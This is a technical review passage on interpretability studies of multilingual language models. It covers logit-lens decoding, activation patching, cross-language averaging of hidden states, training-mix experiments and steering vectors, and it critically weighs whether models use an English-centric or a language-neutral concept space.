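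These results concern the content of an answer more than its language. September is when American schools start, and a concept space that belongs to no language could contain that fact as easily as one close to English. Llama-2's answer 英語 ("English") is in Japanese but factually wrong for Japan. The experiment is good evidence that the training mix affects which facts a model gives by default when the prompt doesn't specify a country. It is weaker evidence about how the middle layers represent those facts. The set is also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and uses only one country per language, so Saudi Arabia represents all Arabic-speaking countries.

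### From English to Japanese by adding one vector

In the toy example with two axes, a state changes from "flower" to 花 when later layers add a fixed amount along the language axis. The preprint describes an attempt to find such a change in Swallow. The researchers chose 30 pairs of English and Japanese words that are single tokens in Swallow's vocabulary, and ran translation prompts with Japanese as the target. English was most probable at around layer 25 of the model's 40. They subtracted each prompt's hidden state at layer 26 from its state at layer 40 and averaged the differences:

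$$s = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\left(h_j^{(40)} - h_j^{(26)}\right)$$

At layer 26, the lens usually gave the English word. When the researchers added $s$ to the layer-26 state, the top tokens became Japanese. If one vector works for many words, what the last layers do must depend little on the word. This fits the idea that a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part.

The researchers also noticed that only a few of the state's 5,120 dimensions changed substantially, and inferred that these dimensions encode language. The averages alone do not establish this, because the last 14 layers also drop context that the model no longer needs and prepare the state for the unembedding matrix. Both changes would contribute to $s$. Repeating the measurement with English as the target would show how much of the vector remains when the language stays the same. The test also decodes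 the shifted state without passing it through the remaining layers, so it does not show that those layers would use it the same way.

### Aya-23 and other multilingual models

A model with many well-represented languages has no obvious pivot language. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, Aya-23-8B, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* Its developer, Cohere, tuned it on instructions in 23 languages after pretraining on a mix described as balanced but never published. The researchers compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data included about 8% multilingual text, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Each prompt gave five word translations and a sixth word to translate. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the synonyms they had for the answer in each of 13 languages.

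When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, became active in layers 20–27. Llama-3.1 showed almost only English until the last layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mostly Chinese throughout. Over 54 translation tasks, Aya-23's probabilities differed significantly from Llama-3.1's for eight of the 13 languages. The output language changed the probabilities of more languages than the input language did (12 versus seven).

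Trinley and colleagues interpret this as Aya-23 drawing on related languages instead of a single pivot. They call the support partial because English still had the highest probability in Aya-23. English is also the input language in the English-to-Chinese example, so its presence there may be unrelated to a pivot. Japanese raises the same doubt as in Zhong and colleagues' study, and Trinley and colleagues say that some Japanese and Chinese tokens probably still overlap.

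Aya-23's instruction tuning is a less likely explanation for the difference, since Bayazit and colleagues found that such tuning hardly shifts estimates of the latent language towards English. The result for Chinese-LLaMA-2 is harder to explain, because the model looks much more Chinese in Trinley and colleagues' study than most continued-training models look specialised in Zhong and colleagues' cloze task. But Trinley and colleagues used a smaller version of the model, a different task and a score that does not multiply over tokens, and any of these could matter.

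They also examined neurons, the individual units inside a layer, using sentences in which they had replaced some words with words from another language. In all three models, including Chinese-LLaMA-2, sentences based on French had more active neurons in common than sentences based on Chinese did. The researchers attribute this more to scripts and relatedness than to training data. However, the average gap was only 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

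Other comparisons suggest that the mix of training languages has some effect, though each has its own difficulty. Kim and Lee measured how well the direction that identifies a language in the hidden states lines up with that language's tokens. For Chinese, the match was 16.43% in models with substantial Chinese training and 3.90% in English-centric ones. *LinguaMap* (2026) applied the logit lens to prompts in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and reports an English bias in the early and middle layers of Qwen but none in Bloom. However, the earlier tuned-lens experiments found that the plain logit lens gives no plausible middle-layer predictions for Bloom, so the method may have failed to detect an English bias there.

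*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) classifies tokens only as English or non-English, because the researchers gave up separating Japanese from Chinese. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. When the researchers inspected the tokens by hand, CAT-Thinking's were mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while many of Qwen-3's and Swallow's were Chinese. Since the questions were in English, their language does not explain the non-English tokens, at least in this case.

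### Experiments that change the training mix

The models above differ in tokeniser, amount of data and starting weights as well as in language mix. The ideal experiment would train otherwise identical models from scratch on different language mixes and then decode their middle layers into words. Several recent studies do part of this.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, varying the share of English from none to all of the text. They measured only how well the models performed. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held up until English reached about 40% of the text. When the other languages were fixed at 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, performance in those languages did not suffer even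 at 60% English.

Foroutan and colleagues also trained models on Slavic languages and languages in Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian helped about equally when they made up no more than half of the data. Russian helped slightly more above that, and the combination worked best. The researchers call such a language a "pivot", but they mean a well-represented language that helps a model learn others, and they did not look at hidden states. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes smaller models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best model's data was 60% Dutch, 20% English and 20% Chinese, and some mixes with Chinese as the largest share also beat an even split. So a dominant language other than English can be useful in training.

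A dominant language may cause a model to share representations across languages. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, using two copies of English with the same grammar and words but separate tokens. When each copy made up half of the training text, the vectors of equivalent tokens were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the cosine rose to 0.28, and the model performed as well on the rarer copy as a single-language model trained on twice as much of it. The even split may have produced less sharing because a model with plenty of data in both languages can learn each separately. However, the researchers could not establish that imbalance had this effect with English and French.

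Balanced models develop shared representations, but perhaps late in training. Inaba and colleagues followed the smaller LLM-jp-3 through six checkpoints. At each one they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer (12 of 24). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They labelled a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language. At step 10,000, many features were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known". By the last checkpoint, at step 988,240, more features responded to both languages, including one that was active wherever a text defined a term in English or Japanese. If the 13B version is similar, the Japanese words that the lens decodes from its middle layers do not imply a separate Japanese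 concept space.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* comes closest to isolating the effect of the mix of training languages. The researchers trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, lowering the share of English from 90% in the first model to 20% in the last and dividing the rest evenly. All the models used a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of each language. A fifth model was trained without English. The researchers then used cross-layer transcoders to break the models' computations down into features. These transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of a model's layers instead of a single hidden state. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across the languages, on a scale from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature active equally often in all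 five.

In every mix, the scores were low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared representations can therefore form in the middle layers without English or any other dominant language, at least in models of this size (178 million parameters).

The score doesn't measure whether the shared space leans towards English, though. A feature for "flower" could be equally active in all five languages and still point more towards the English word than the others. Another of the study's measurements does suggest a lean towards English, since the features specific to other languages overlapped with the English ones by 77% to 84%, and the overlap rose with the share of English in training. So the training mix seems to affect how close other languages are to English, while the division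 into early, middle and late layers stays the same.

*Double Trouble* reports that adding a second language changes the middle layers. The differences between bilingual and English-only models were largest there on average and close to zero in the token vectors. They remained whether the models were matched on the amount of English text or the number of training steps. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. These results are hard to reconcile with a fully neutral space, where the mix of training languages should make little difference to the middle layers. But the cause may be the subject matter of the training text rather than its language. Chinese text covers different subjects from English text, and that alone could move a concept like "wedding dress".

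In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) used the logit lens to compare two versions of the English-only model OLMo 2. They continued training one on ordinary text in ten Asian languages and the other on sentences in those languages paired with English translations. In both cases, a quarter of the training data was English text of the kind used in the model's original training. On Chinese cloze prompts, both versions still had a clear English phase around layer 24 of 32. In layers 30 and 31, the version trained on paired sentences gave English more probability than the other version did, and at layer 30 Chinese overtook English only late in that version's training.

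The two versions had the same tokeniser, starting weights and amount of data, so the difference must come from the added text. The paired sentences could have caused it by linking each Chinese phrase to an English one, or by raising the English share of the added tokens to about half, compared with a quarter in the other version. The persistence of the English phase is less surprising, because Nguyen and colleagues added 34.7 billion tokens, under 1% of the four trillion the model had already seen. Swallow's developers added about 5%, and in their model Japanese appeared alongside English without replacing it.

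## Moving hidden states between prompts to separate concept from language

The logit lens finds English words in Llama-2's middle layers and Japanese words in LLM-jp-3's, but it cannot show whether later layers use them. Dumas and colleagues tested what later layers use in word translation by copying hidden states from one prompt into another. They concluded that models represent concepts independently of language.

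### How activation patching works

Activation patching involves two runs of the same model. In the first run, the researcher saves hidden states from a source prompt. In the second, the model processes a target prompt, and the researcher overwrites one or more of its states with the saved ones. Copying the state at position $i'$ of the source prompt $S$ into position $i$ of the target prompt $T$, after layer $j$, means setting

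$$h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's states for this prompt contain several kinds of information, including the landmark, the language and the fact that a location should follow. Activation patching copies a state from a source prompt into this one, and the choice of source prompt determines which kinds of information change. "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If copying a state from that prompt moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the state must contain the landmark in a form that later layers use. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would change the language and keep the landmark.

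Patching can detect information that the logit lens misses, because the model's later layers decode the copied states. But a successful patch shows only that those states are sufficient to change the answer; they may not be necessary, since the model could hold the same information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

### Copying the state just before the answer

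Dumas and colleagues used translation prompts like those of Wendler and colleagues, with five solved examples followed by a word to translate. In their main illustration, the source prompt translates the German word for "book" into Italian, so the answer is "libro". The target prompt translates the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, so the answer is 柠檬. Since the prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, the answer after patching indicates what came from the copied state.

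They ran 200 such pairs of prompts through Llama-2-7B, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary. For each concept, they took all the words that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for it in a given language and added up the probabilities of the words' first tokens, so French "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as "shop". They left out pairs of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

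The first experiment copied only the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, which is the opening quotation mark after which the answer should come. The researchers tried each of the 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layer at which the state was copied | Most probable answer | Source of the concept | Source of the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
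| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 16–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

A patch overwrites the information gathered so far at the last position, but later layers can still attend to the rest of the French-to-Chinese prompt and gather it again. After a patch at layer 8, they recover both the concept of lemon and Chinese as the output language. By layer 12, the copied state specifies Italian as the output language, and later layers do not change it back to Chinese. They still retrieve the concept from the French word, so the model outputs "limone". From about layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept of book.

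So the last position receives the output language before it receives the concept. The model may still have worked out the concept much earlier, at the position of the French word. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found the opposite order in experiments on recalling facts. Qian and Scherrer have since patched states in the translation of longer text.

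The researchers checked the early layers by copying states from nonsense prompts. One prompt kept the layout of a translation prompt but filled it with random words in random languages, so it had no sensible answer. Patching from it at layers 0–11 did not make the Chinese answer less probable. When the source prompt contained only a label and an opening quotation mark, the Chinese answer became less probable from layer 4 onwards. Before layer 12, the last token's state seems to contain little more than a marker for where the translation should go. Replacing the quotation marks with "@" made little difference at layers 5–11, but shuffling the characters of the prompt made the right answer very improbable.

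Dumas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The middle phase, in which the model produces the target concept in the source prompt's language, was weaker in the last three. They suggest that these three models work out the language and the concept closer to the same time.

### Independent or entangled

The first experiment never produced the Chinese word for "book". Every patch at a layer late enough to transfer the concept "book" also changed the output language to Italian, so the results fit two hypotheses.

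Under the first hypothesis, H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It infers the output language from the examples, identifies the concept, and combines the two in the last layers, which requires one decoding mechanism for each output language. Under the second, H2, a concept is always entangled with a language. The model has a German version of "book" and a French version of "lemon", and needs a separate mechanism to map from each language to every other. For ten languages, H1 requires 10 mechanisms and H2 requires 90. Both hypotheses can explain the output "limone", because under H2 the copied state would redirect the French version of "lemon" from the French-to-Chinese mechanism to the French-to-Italian one.

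Next, the researchers copied the hidden states at the last token of the German word to be translated in the source prompt, and used them to overwrite those at the French word's last token in the target prompt. They replaced the state at a starting layer and at every layer after it, because the prompt's last position reads the concept over several layers, roughly 16–20, and could pick up the lemon concept from any state left unpatched.

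When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to 书, the Chinese word for "book". From layer 16 on, the patch came too late because the last position had already taken in information about the lemon. Patching can therefore change the concept without changing the output language, as well as the reverse, which produced "limone".

Dumas and colleagues consider this result compatible with both hypotheses, since under H2 the German-to-Chinese mechanism could process a German representation of "book". But the model would have to use that mechanism even though every example in the target prompt is in French and Chinese. H2 therefore fits the result only if the copied state itself determines which mechanism the model uses. If the examples determined it, the French-to-Chinese mechanism would receive a German input and should fail.

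### Averaging one concept over several languages

To separate the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. Suppose, as in H1, that the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

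The concept part is unchanged because it is the same in every term. The language parts average to something that belongs to no particular language.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the concept part and five language parts all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The state for a single language then has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. Averaging all five states shrinks the language parts to a combined length of 0.45 and raises the cosine to 0.91. Later layers should therefore be able to read the concept more easily from the average than from any single language's state.

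Under H2, the five states have no common part for averaging to preserve. If they were unrelated vectors of equal length, their average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them. The model would have to translate a mixture of five different versions of the concept, each present at less than half its usual strength. Dumas and colleagues expected this mixture to lower the probability of the correct translation.

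The input languages of the source prompts were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the word to be translated and copied the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, again from a starting layer onwards. The Chinese word for the source concept was then more probable than with a single source prompt.

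As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that had the same final word but different examples. This did not help, so the gain comes from combining languages, not just from smoothing out differences between prompts. They compare the effect to a majority vote. If the model maps a word to slightly the wrong concept in one language, the other languages outweigh the error, whereas more prompts with the same German word would repeat it.

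The gain from averaging also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Gemma 2 2B was used only in a further experiment on definitions.

### Writing definitions from averaged states

This scoring method checks only the first token of a translation, and a state could contain enough to select that token without containing much of the word's meaning. Dumas and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could define a concept from averaged states. Their target prompt listed words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". It ended with a new word, and they replaced that word's states with averages for a different concept. Some averages came from translation prompts and others from definition prompts in several languages. The model then wrote a definition freely.

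To score a definition, the researchers used a separate model that converts sentences in many languages into vectors, and compared the result with the average vector of BabelNet's own definitions. They included four baselines:

- a randomly chosen BabelNet definition of the concept, compared with the remaining ones;
- the definition that the model writes when the prompt contains the right word in the right language;
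- the definition that it writes when the prompt contains the word in another language, without any patching;
- the word itself in place of a definition.

The last baseline is a useful check because the sentence vector for "ant" alone may already be fairly similar to the vector for a definition of an ant.

In Llama-2-7B, definitions generated from patched states scored about as well as or better than those from ordinary prompting when the output was in English, Chinese or French. States averaged over several languages produced slightly better definitions than states from one language. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model seems to build similar representations of a concept for both tasks. Aya 23 and Gemma 2 showed the same trends, with Estonian among Gemma's output languages.

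The result extends the evidence beyond the first token of a noun. But the score is fairly coarse, because two definitions can have similar vectors and still differ in details. Dumas and colleagues also measured the probability the patched models assigned to the BabelNet definitions, but left this out of their main analysis because it depended too much on wording.

### How strongly the averages count against entanglement

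The averaging test counts against H2, but H2's prediction is less certain than H1's. The average still contains each version of the concept, though weakly. If the German-to-Chinese, Dutch-to-Chinese and other mechanisms each responded to their own version, all of them would favour 书, and their effects could add up. Averaging fails under H2 only if the mechanisms interfere with one another, which Dumas and colleagues assume without testing separately. Brinton and colleagues' translation scores are separate evidence against a mechanism for each language pair.

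Another limitation is that Chinese was one of the five input languages and also the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore came from a prompt in which the model had just read the answer or a synonym of it. That could explain some of the gain even if the model's representations entangle concept and language. The definition experiment avoids this problem for French, because none of its source prompts used French.

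Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test with stricter rules, mainly on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained largely on European languages. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They also required the whole output word to be right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. For most language pairs, translation from the averaged states was at least as accurate as ordinary translation. A patch from a single prompt in the same language pair gave equal or lower accuracy, so patching does not help by itself. The test was less strict for Chinese answers because the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin.

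Körner and colleagues also tested 26 EuroLLM training checkpoints and found that moving averaged states between prompts worked from early in training. Inaba and colleagues found that shared features became common only later in the training of a Japanese-English model. EuroLLM's training text included translated sentences from the start, which may have led it to develop shared representations sooner, but the two studies also measured different things.

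An averaged state may also be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention often create such states. They also showed, in small constructed networks, that an unnatural state can activate an otherwise unused pathway and still give the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a dispute over how often a related problem occurs in practice. The measured effect of a patch also includes interactions with states that the researcher did not change (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*), so the rest of the prompt matters too.

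None of these studies tested averages over languages. An unnatural state could give the right answer in one model through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but this is a less likely explanation for six models that improved on translation, and it would also have to account for the definitions. It remains possible, so the experiments are better treated as evidence about what the later layers can use, which may be more than they use in an ordinary translation.

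### A model with an English-like intermediate state

Even if H2 is false, H1 leaves open what the shared part of the state is. Suppose that a model turned every input word into the state for its English equivalent, $e_C$, plus a remainder $r_\ell$ that depended on the input language. The average would be

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(e_C + r_{\ell_i}\right) = e_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{\ell_i}$$

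This has the same form as the average under H1. The English-like part would survive, the remainders would blend, and later layers would translate the result into Chinese. Such a model would pass the averaging test and probably write good definitions too. The main translation experiment used no English prompts, but this does not rule out the explanation, since the English would arise inside the model.

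The test can therefore show that languages share a code, but not what kind of code it is. The result is evidence against separate spaces for each language, but it is consistent with literal translation into English, a concept space biased toward English, or a neutral one. It is also compatible with Wendler and colleagues' finding that the concept space lies closer to English.

As a control, Körner and colleagues took source states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the common code were simply the state for the English word, other source states should rarely do better than these. For English answers, the copying states did best at first, with the multilingual averages not far behind. For Chinese and Russian answers, the averages did as well or better, even though neither average included any English. This is evidence against a purely English intermediate state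 in EuroLLM.

The evidence is weaker for models with more English in their training. English made up half of EuroLLM's training text at first and about a third later, far less than in Llama-2's. Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English corpus, and found that English states generally did better than the averages. But they tested it only with English answers, which give English states an advantage. And in EuroLLM, ordinary translation from English into Chinese or Russian was at least as accurate as the best patching result.

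Ambiguous English words would allow a more direct test. "Spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, and German has separate words for the two. A researcher could copy the state for "Frühling", the German word for the season, into a French-to-Chinese prompt and check whether the Chinese word for a coil becomes more probable. If the model translates literally into English, the coil word should become more probable because "spring" has both meanings. A concept space that separates the two meanings would not cause this error, whether or not it leans towards English.

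### Whether averaging removes ambiguity

Averaging over languages can also help by resolving ambiguous words. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and a prompt with only that word doesn't show which is meant. Most other languages use a different word for each, so an average over those languages for the concept "lawyer" contains little or no information about avocados.

In Körner and colleagues' experiment, EuroLLM translated "avocat" as "avocado" under ordinary prompting but as "attorney", the expected answer, with the averaged hidden state. For Spanish "mañana", the answer changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging also stopped the model from copying French words that look English, so "tour" became "tower". After having native speakers label the outputs, the researchers concluded that some of the apparent improvement came from changes in which meaning the model chose,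 or in whether it translated at all, rather than from better translation.

Dumas and colleagues' control cannot rule out this explanation. An ambiguous German word is ambiguous in all five German-to-Italian prompts, so averaging over them does not remove the ambiguity; only a change of language does. The control would therefore show no gain whether averaging across languages reduces noise in the concept or picks out the right sense of the word.

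So the increase in probability is weak evidence about how precisely each language represents a concept. It is still evidence for a common code, because averaging the states for different languages' words would make "attorney" more likely only by accident if those states had nothing in common that later layers could use. The fact that the averaged state works at all is better evidence for H1 than the size of the improvement.

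### Beyond picturable nouns

Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts and that more complex ones might behave differently. They also left out concepts specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Such a word would also help test whether models use an English-like code, because English has no single word for the model to pass through. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), adds that translation prompts alone cannot establish how models process multilingual text in general. Language and concept could still be entangled in ways too subtle for these experiments to detect.

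Tests on picturable nouns such as "lemon" and "book" probably overstate how much languages share. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares representations of 101 basic concepts across languages in NLLB-200. After a correction for directions that all the vectors share, the average similarity was 0.58. It was 0.77 for nouns for people, but only 0.45 for pronouns and words such as "this" and "here". NLLB-200 was built for translation and has a separate encoder, so these figures may not carry over to Llama-2.

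Körner and colleagues extended the range to 398 concepts, including abstract ones, though still only nouns. Averaging worked less well for rare words. With French or Spanish input and English output, patched translations of the rarest concepts were wrong more often than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest the model has not aligned these words well across languages. Many errors were still close in meaning, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", so a rare concept may reach the shared space in a vaguer form.

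Schut and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the concept space is universal. They argue that if it were, interventions based on text in any language should work equally well, and they report that English text works better. They also note that a translation prompt has one correct next token, whereas open-ended writing can continue in many ways, so the two kinds of experiment may reveal different behaviour.

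## Steering text in other languages with vectors taken from English

Schut and colleagues base their case against a universal concept space largely on steering experiments. To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its hidden states as it generates text and checks whether the text moves towards a chosen topic, tone or language.

### How to build a steering vector

Activation patching replaces a hidden state, whereas steering only shifts it:

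$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma\, v^{(j)}$$

Here $v^{(j)}$ is the steering vector for layer $j$, and the number $\gamma$ sets its strength. The simplest steering vector is the difference between two words' hidden states, such as "love" minus "hate". Schut and colleagues used sets of sentences instead. For the topic "animal", they took sentences containing the word and subtracted the average state of a contrasting set:

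$$v_{\text{topic}} = \bar{h}(\text{topic sentences}) - \bar{h}(\text{contrasting sentences})$$

For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the researchers used a general collection of sentences as the contrasting set. They built language vectors in the same way, for example by subtracting English from Dutch, and used them to push the model towards the desired output language.

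Both sets of sentences for a topic vector are in the same language, so most of the language information should cancel. If the hidden states were exact sums of a concept part and a language part, as Dumas and colleagues suppose, the result would be

$$(z_{\text{topic}} + z_\ell) - (z_{\text{contrast}} + z_\ell) = z_{\text{topic}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$$

and every language would give the same topic vector. In practice, topic vectors from different languages had a cosine of about 0.8. Adding the matching language vectors brought them closer together, so at least part of the difference comes from language.

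### English words in open-ended writing

Schut and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27b, Aya-23-35B and Mixtral-8x22B. They created a dataset of 72 target words, each with 10 sentences and 10 prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. GPT-4o wrote the text and native speakers corrected it. The prompts allow more than one continuation. For example, "She took a" can be followed by "bus" or "walk".

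Before steering the models, Schut and colleagues had each one write 720 sentences and applied the logit lens to every word. GPT-4o then compared each word with the English words the lens returned and rated the best match from 1 to 5. Words rated 4 (a close synonym) or higher counted as routed through English. The table gives the share of words that counted, along with the number of training languages they list for each model.

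| Model | Training languages | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 67% | 72% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 63% | 71% | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 57% | 58% | 51% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 49% | 50% | 58% | 41% | 50% |

The averages fall as the number of training languages rises, which fits the training-mix account. The pattern is less consistent within each model. Dutch has the lowest share in Llama, where it is not a listed language, and the highest in Aya, where it is. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models route more through English, but Aya is half the size of Llama and did so least.

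Some words are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, so the researchers marked the part of each share that such words could explain. Mandarin needs no correction, and its shares still range from 41% to 71%, so shared spelling can't explain the whole result. German may need more correction than an exact comparison of spellings gives. The researchers counted no target words as the same in German and English, but "Bus", "Taxi" and "Radio" differ only in their capital letter.

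Nouns and verbs decoded as English most often. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. In a French sentence about a boat, for example, Llama's layers gave the English for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". Pronouns are a less clear case, since "they" appeared in English during a Dutch sentence.

Schut and colleagues suggested, based on the same Dutch example, that models may plan ahead in English, because "growing" appeared several tokens before Llama generated "kweken" (to grow). However, the prompt began with "Ze telen hun eigen" (they grow their own), so "growing" could have come from "telen".

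The scoring is also lenient. GPT-4o was instructed to give "turned" full marks as a match for Dutch "bleek" (turned out), and each word could match any English candidate on a list. It would help to know how often the same lists contain a match for an unrelated word. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact shares, because all four were tested the same way.

### Steering towards a topic

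To test whether the models use these English words, the researchers gave each model a prompt in one language and steered it with a topic vector from the same language or another. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not become incoherent or repetitive. They chose the steering strengths using five held-out words, tried the topic vectors at every fifth layer, and reported results for the best layers.

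English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language itself. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models select topic words in a space close to English and convert them later. They suggest two ways to reconcile this with the evidence for language-neutral concepts. Single-word tasks may differ from open-ended writing, or a model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes. The second explanation fits the logit-lens results better than the patching results, because Dumas and colleagues tested what later layers could use.

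### Blending two versions of a fact

Another of their experiments gives more support to a shared space. Schut and colleagues took the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages and blended them in varying proportions. If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, a blend of the Dutch and English states for Canada's capital is

$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

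If both versions of the fact share a representation, the fact keeps its full strength whatever the value of $\alpha$, and only the language changes. The models roughly fit this prediction, since their accuracy on the blends usually lay between their accuracies in the two languages. But as in the averaging experiments on concepts, two separate versions of "Ottawa" could also add up to the right answer.

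All four models were most likely to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centric space. But this tendency may arise when a model selects its output words. Schut and colleagues note that models often continue in English when the prompt is in another language. The names of capitals also give only limited evidence of which language a model used. "Ottawa" is the same in English, Dutch, French and German, so the language is clear only from a name that differs, such as Vienna, which is "Wien" in German.

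### The semantic hub hypothesis

Three months earlier, Wu and colleagues had compared English vectors with vectors from the output language and found them about equally effective. They propose that a language model brings different languages, program code, images and sounds into one space. They borrow the idea from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from "spokes" such as vision and hearing.

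The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states, whatever form they come in. Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese-dominated Baichuan-2 and the multilingual BLOOM, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

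The second claim is that the dominant language anchors the hub. Given a Chinese sentence that begins "This paper is so hard to", the state in an English-dominant model should lie closer to the English token "write" than to its Chinese equivalent. On 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, Llama-3's states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English token for the next word than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, English text produced states closer to Chinese. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear dominant language, and the nearest tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. The logit lens may work badly on BLOOM. But BLOOM passed the similarity test, which does not use the lens, so a model can have a hub without a detectable anchor.

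Anchoring also appears for inputs that are not in any human language:

- **Arithmetic.** When Llama-3 was about to complete a sum, its middle layers gave the English word for the number about as much probability as the numeral.
- **Code.** After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and", which is how an English list might continue, over "or" and "not".
- **Images.** For patches of plain colour, the token nearest to the middle-layer states of the image model LLaVA was the right colour word up to about 20% of the time.

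LLaVA has no tokens for image patches, so the token nearest to its hidden state for a red patch has to be a piece of text. The English word "red" is a good label for that state, but this hardly shows that the model translated the picture into English. Similarly, if the nearest token during a translation from French to Chinese is "flower", this hardly shows that the model translated the French into English.

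Wu and colleagues used steering to check that later layers depend on the hub. For sentiment, they subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" and added the difference while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They compared this with "Bueno" minus "Malo" in Spanish and the equivalent pair in Chinese. The English vector worked about as well as the one from the text's own language, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance. They took the vectors from the middle layers because the token vectors for "Good" and "Bueno" might already be aligned, which could make steering work without any hub.

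Vectors taken from English words could also steer arithmetic and code. A vector from "three" to "two" made the models change a sum such as "4=1+3" to "4=1+2+1" in over 90% of cases at the best steering strength. The models had to add the missing 1 after producing the "2", so the vector changed the calculation as well as the next token. In Python code, a vector made from the words "start" and "end" changed "range(end)" to "range(0, end)" up to 67% of the time.

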